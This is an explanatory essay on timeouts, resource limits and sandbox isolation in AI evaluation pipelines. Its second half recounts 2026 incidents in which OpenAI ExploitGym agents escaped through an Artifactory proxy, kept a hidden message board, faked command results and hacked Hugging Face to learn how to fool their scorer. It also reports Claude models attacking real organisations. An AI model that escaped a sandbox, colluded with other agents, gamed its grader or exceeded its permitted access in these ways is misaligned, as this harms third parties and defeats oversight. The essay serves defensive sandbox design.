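BenchExec doesn't limit output, because Beyer and colleagues expect that a tool that prints too much will mainly slow itself down. That is reasonable for a verifier in a competition, but less so for an AI agent. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever. The platform saved the output so that users could retrieve it later, and the saved copy grew to tens of gigabytes. Limiting the files the command could write wouldn't have helped, because it wrote none itself.

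*The Missing Half* (2026) reports that several open-source projects for training models on code don't use a sandbox.

### What a timeout means

A timeout means only that the program didn't finish within the limit on that machine. It might have finished a second later or run forever, so the pipeline should record the result as undecided.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* gives checkers 68.7 minutes to check all of Mathlib, which is valid. Three of the 36 entries show an hourglass instead of a result, presumably because they ran out of time. Recording these as rejections would imply that three checkers had found Mathlib invalid.

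Treating a timeout as a pass is more dangerous. Suppose a pipeline searches for an input that breaks a program and accepts the program if it finds none within a minute. A generator could then get bad code accepted by making it so slow that the search runs out of time before it reaches the failing input.

Treating a timeout as a failure rejects valid proofs that take a long time to check. Someone might then wrongly conclude that the theorem is false or that the model can't prove it. During training, the model would also lose its reward for a correct proof, perhaps only because the machine was busy. Over time this would favour proofs that are quick to check, even if the developers cared only about correctness.

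Counting a timeout as a failure is fair when speed is part of the task. RSI-Bench measures how many theorems a program can prove within a budget, so a proof that takes 181 seconds is too slow, even though the theorem may be true and the proof valid.

RSI-Bench voids the whole run if the pipeline fails because the model endpoint is down, Lean is unavailable or the benchmark can't isolate the submitted program. This fails closed and avoids penalizing the agent for an outage it didn't cause. But according to RSI-Bench's scoring note for the same task, a grader failure "writes 0", the same score as proving nothing. Unless the benchmark records the reason separately, nobody could tell a run that hit an outage from one that proved nothing.

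The rules don't fully account for a slow endpoint. If one reply takes 100 seconds, the program loses more than half its time to a delay it can't control. One agent had its program time the model calls and Lean checks and adjust its plans accordingly. That is sensible, but the score still depends partly on the endpoint's speed during the run. The benchmark could avoid this by not counting time spent waiting for the model, since it already limits calls and tokens.

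| What happened | What to record | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The checker found an error | Rejected | Count it against the candidate |
| The work reached a limit | Undecided, and which limit | Retry with a higher limit, or count it as unsolved if the limit is part of the task |
| The endpoint, checker or sandbox wasn't available | Void | Fix the fault and repeat the run |

Training systems need the same distinctions. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a system with a 10-second limit per execution. If the sandbox itself fails, the system tries up to five times, waiting a minute between attempts, and gives a reward of zero if they all fail. Training compares each answer's reward with others in its group, so if the whole group gets zero, the model doesn't change.

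This works only if the fault affects the whole group. Suppose four of eight answers pass and earn 1, three fail and earn 0, and the sandbox crashes on the last one, which also gets 0. The average is 0.5, so training would discourage the last answer as if it had failed. It would be better to leave that answer out of the comparison.

It also helps to tell the model when a call has timed out. In *CodeDance* (2025), the sandbox stops a call after 15 seconds, reports the timeout and discards any partial changes, so the next call starts from the last successful step.

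### How many workers a limit needs

If 1,000 candidates all reach a 180-second limit, they use

1,000 × 180 = 180,000 seconds,

or 50 hours of worker time. That occupies 50 workers for an hour, or 10 workers for five hours.

Usually only a few candidates reach the time limit, but they can still take much of the worker time. If the limit is 180 seconds, and 950 candidates finish in 10 seconds each while 50 reach the limit, the 950 use 9,500 seconds and the 50 use 9,000, so 5 per cent of the candidates take nearly half the worker time.

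Small limits on each execution can also add up. The training system in *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) allows each execution 10 seconds and 512 MB of memory, but runs 192 executions per task. If they all timed out, one task would use 32 minutes of worker time. Running them all at once could require 96 GB of memory.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) recommends a separate timeout for each stage, such as setting up the sandbox, running the agent and checking its work. This way, a sandbox that hangs during setup doesn't use up the agent's time, and one stuck attempt is less likely to delay the whole batch.

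A shorter limit frees workers but loses more slow, valid results. To estimate how many are lost, the owner can rerun a sample of the timeouts with a much higher limit. Rerunning 10 of the 50 timeouts with a limit of 1,800 seconds would take at most five hours of worker time. If none finish, raising the original limit probably wouldn't recover many results. If half finish and pass, the original limit is too low for that kind of work.

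## Evaluation environments that failed in 2026

Tests of a model's hacking ability are unusually demanding on a sandbox because the model is instructed to break into something and the developer has usually switched off the safeguards that would make it refuse. In July 2026, agents in such a test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests.

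### The boundary OpenAI intended

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a flag. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the environment. Each agent had its own container with a command line, Python and a way to install packages. Controls outside the container governed its network access, and the agents had no direct connection to the internet. Each agent was also meant to work alone.

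The agents still needed packages, so OpenAI let them contact one internal service, a self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory. Artifactory downloaded packages from public registries and passed them on, so it had its own internet connection.

This design depended on agents being able to use Artifactory only to get packages. A network allowlist can't enforce that, because it controls which services a program may contact but not what those services do next. Agents could also leave messages for each other in Artifactory and exploit its flaws to make it send requests to addresses they chose.

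### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking if anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared Artifactory login with write access.

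The problem then grew:

- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.
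- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory service failed on 6 July. Another succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the service came online.

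### Five days in July

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board, this time made of folder names. The next day, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. A second agent did the same and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents uploaded specially made datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal secrets and then to run the agents' commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the software that processed uploaded datasets had two faults that let a dataset run code.

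In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several of Hugging Face's clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to investigate, but that alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

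METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents involved. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but a majority of those that found the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. A few agents refused and called the attack unethical in their recorded reasoning.

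### What the agents were looking for

The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to compute the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper introducing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the record of its work, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR concludes that this was probably the main motive for the attack, because the agents hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

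Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test solutions. METR's explanation is better supported because METR could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from about 17,600 recorded actions. However, METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, relied heavily on AI models they describe as often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information.

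OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, although the agents broke into Hugging Face to get past such a check. An agent could have passed by submitting a computed flag without attacking the target.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In about 7% of those METR examined, an agent had faked the result of at least one command, though METR saw only small trials of the technique. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR thought a grader would have used similar transcripts. A pipeline that treats transcripts as evidence should record commands and results somewhere the agent can't reach.

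Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, so a smaller token budget might have reduced the risk. But OpenAI had set some budgets very high to measure the limits of what its models could do.

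### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The runs used an environment supplied by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

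- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.
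- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

These attacks used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and Claude didn't have to defeat any sandbox to carry them out. The earliest took place in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed them.

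Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in a test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had internet access by design.

### Could a probe have found the gaps?

| What happened | State of the protection | Could a capability-escalation test have shown it? |
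|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages | Absent, since Artifactory didn't separate its users | Yes, with two sandboxes |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet | Defeated through unknown flaws in Artifactory | Not by trying a direct connection |
| Claude reached the internet from Irregular's environment | Misconfigured | Yes, by trying a direct connection |
| Mythos 5 misused the internet in the institute's test | Left off on purpose | No, because the connection was allowed |

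The Irregular case is the simplest. A script that tried to contact one outside server would have revealed the open connection before the first run, and Anthropic agrees that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped. The script should run on every machine in the exercise, including those the model is supposed to break into, because Anthropic says the open connection affected machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation. Testing only Claude's starting container might have missed some of them.

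A tester could look for the message board by writing a marker from one sandbox and checking for it from another. The test should try several kinds of entry, because one that only created files, as the agents did in May, could have missed the folder names they used in July.

OpenAI's internet leak would have been much harder to find. A probe that tried to connect directly would have been refused, as the agent was on 9 July, and the sandbox would have passed the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench wouldn't have covered this route either, because it tests container escapes and the agents got out through a service they were allowed to use.

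A better test would have included Artifactory. The tester would set up a server outside the sandbox, try from inside to make Artifactory contact it, and watch the server for requests. This requires a person or model skilled at attacking Artifactory, but after 26 May one trick was known to work. OpenAI could have made that trick a permanent test and, more importantly, stopped assuming that Artifactory was a safe intermediary.

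A test with deliberate internet access needs an allowlist of sites before there is any restriction for a probe to test.

### What the developers changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required each job in the research environment to run inside a small virtual machine, at first with no outbound network access. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the research model that had driven most of the attack.

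OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now applies its strictest security requirements to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, the model it was developing at the time. It kept many of these jobs paused until they could move to the new environments.

The new design puts one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies saved copies of web content for particular tasks. OpenAI is also building automated tests in which its own models regularly try to break the controls. As OpenAI points out, the tests need repeating because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

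Before the incident, OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. The rule about pausing may matter more, because on 27 June staff received an alert, identified the evaluation responsible and let it continue.

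OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. That would be a great improvement, but it isn't containment, because a single agent found the 14 credentials and a single agent found the first way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

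Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OODA Loop reports that some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring after most training had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each team had to meet defined security criteria before its members could return to their old work.

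In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later, less reassuring assessment, it said its pre-release checks hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. It has added a test that gives the model a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. This tests whether the model stays within its limits, so it complements a probe of the sandbox but can't replace one.

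Hugging Face fixed the two faults in its dataset software, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also learned that investigators may need a model they can run themselves. Commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained malicious commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

### Poor sandboxes or capable agents

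There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI's sandbox was badly designed and run. Many jobs shared one login, the monitors were off, and on 19 July agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take over a machine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how many warnings the company missed. Irregular's environment wasn't isolated at all.

The other reading is that agents have become good enough at finding flaws that any service they can contact is now part of the boundary. Willison (2026) goes too far in concluding that the best models, without extra guardrails, "will find an exploit if there is one to be found." In the period METR studied, hundreds of agents worked for days without finding a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. But Willison also points out that Artifactory's release notes list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI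 staff, so an owner who fixed one would still have had seven others.

The events of early July favour the second reading as a guide to choosing a repair. OpenAI treated the first break-in as a set of faults to fix. It removed the shared login, blocked the known paths and rebuilt the service, but agents reached the internet again within two days. Better maintenance would have helped, though the underlying problem was that a complicated program was connected to both the agents and the internet.

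A pipeline's owner can check for this problem by listing every service the sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on. If the internet appears anywhere on the list, the sandbox is isolated only as long as no service along the way has a flaw that the generator can exploit. A Lean pipeline can avoid this by downloading Mathlib in advance and giving the sandbox a read-only copy. For work that needs many packages, the owner can fill a package server beforehand and then cut its outgoing connection. Requests sent through a flaw like Artifactory's would then not reach the internet.

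Cutting the connection will leave some tasks without a file they need, because nobody thought to include it. The trouble at OpenAI began this way in May, when agents without the files they needed started probing Artifactory. Before cutting the connection, the owner should check that each task can be completed with what is in the sandbox. The generator should also have an accepted way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI has begun to reward its models in training for reporting this.
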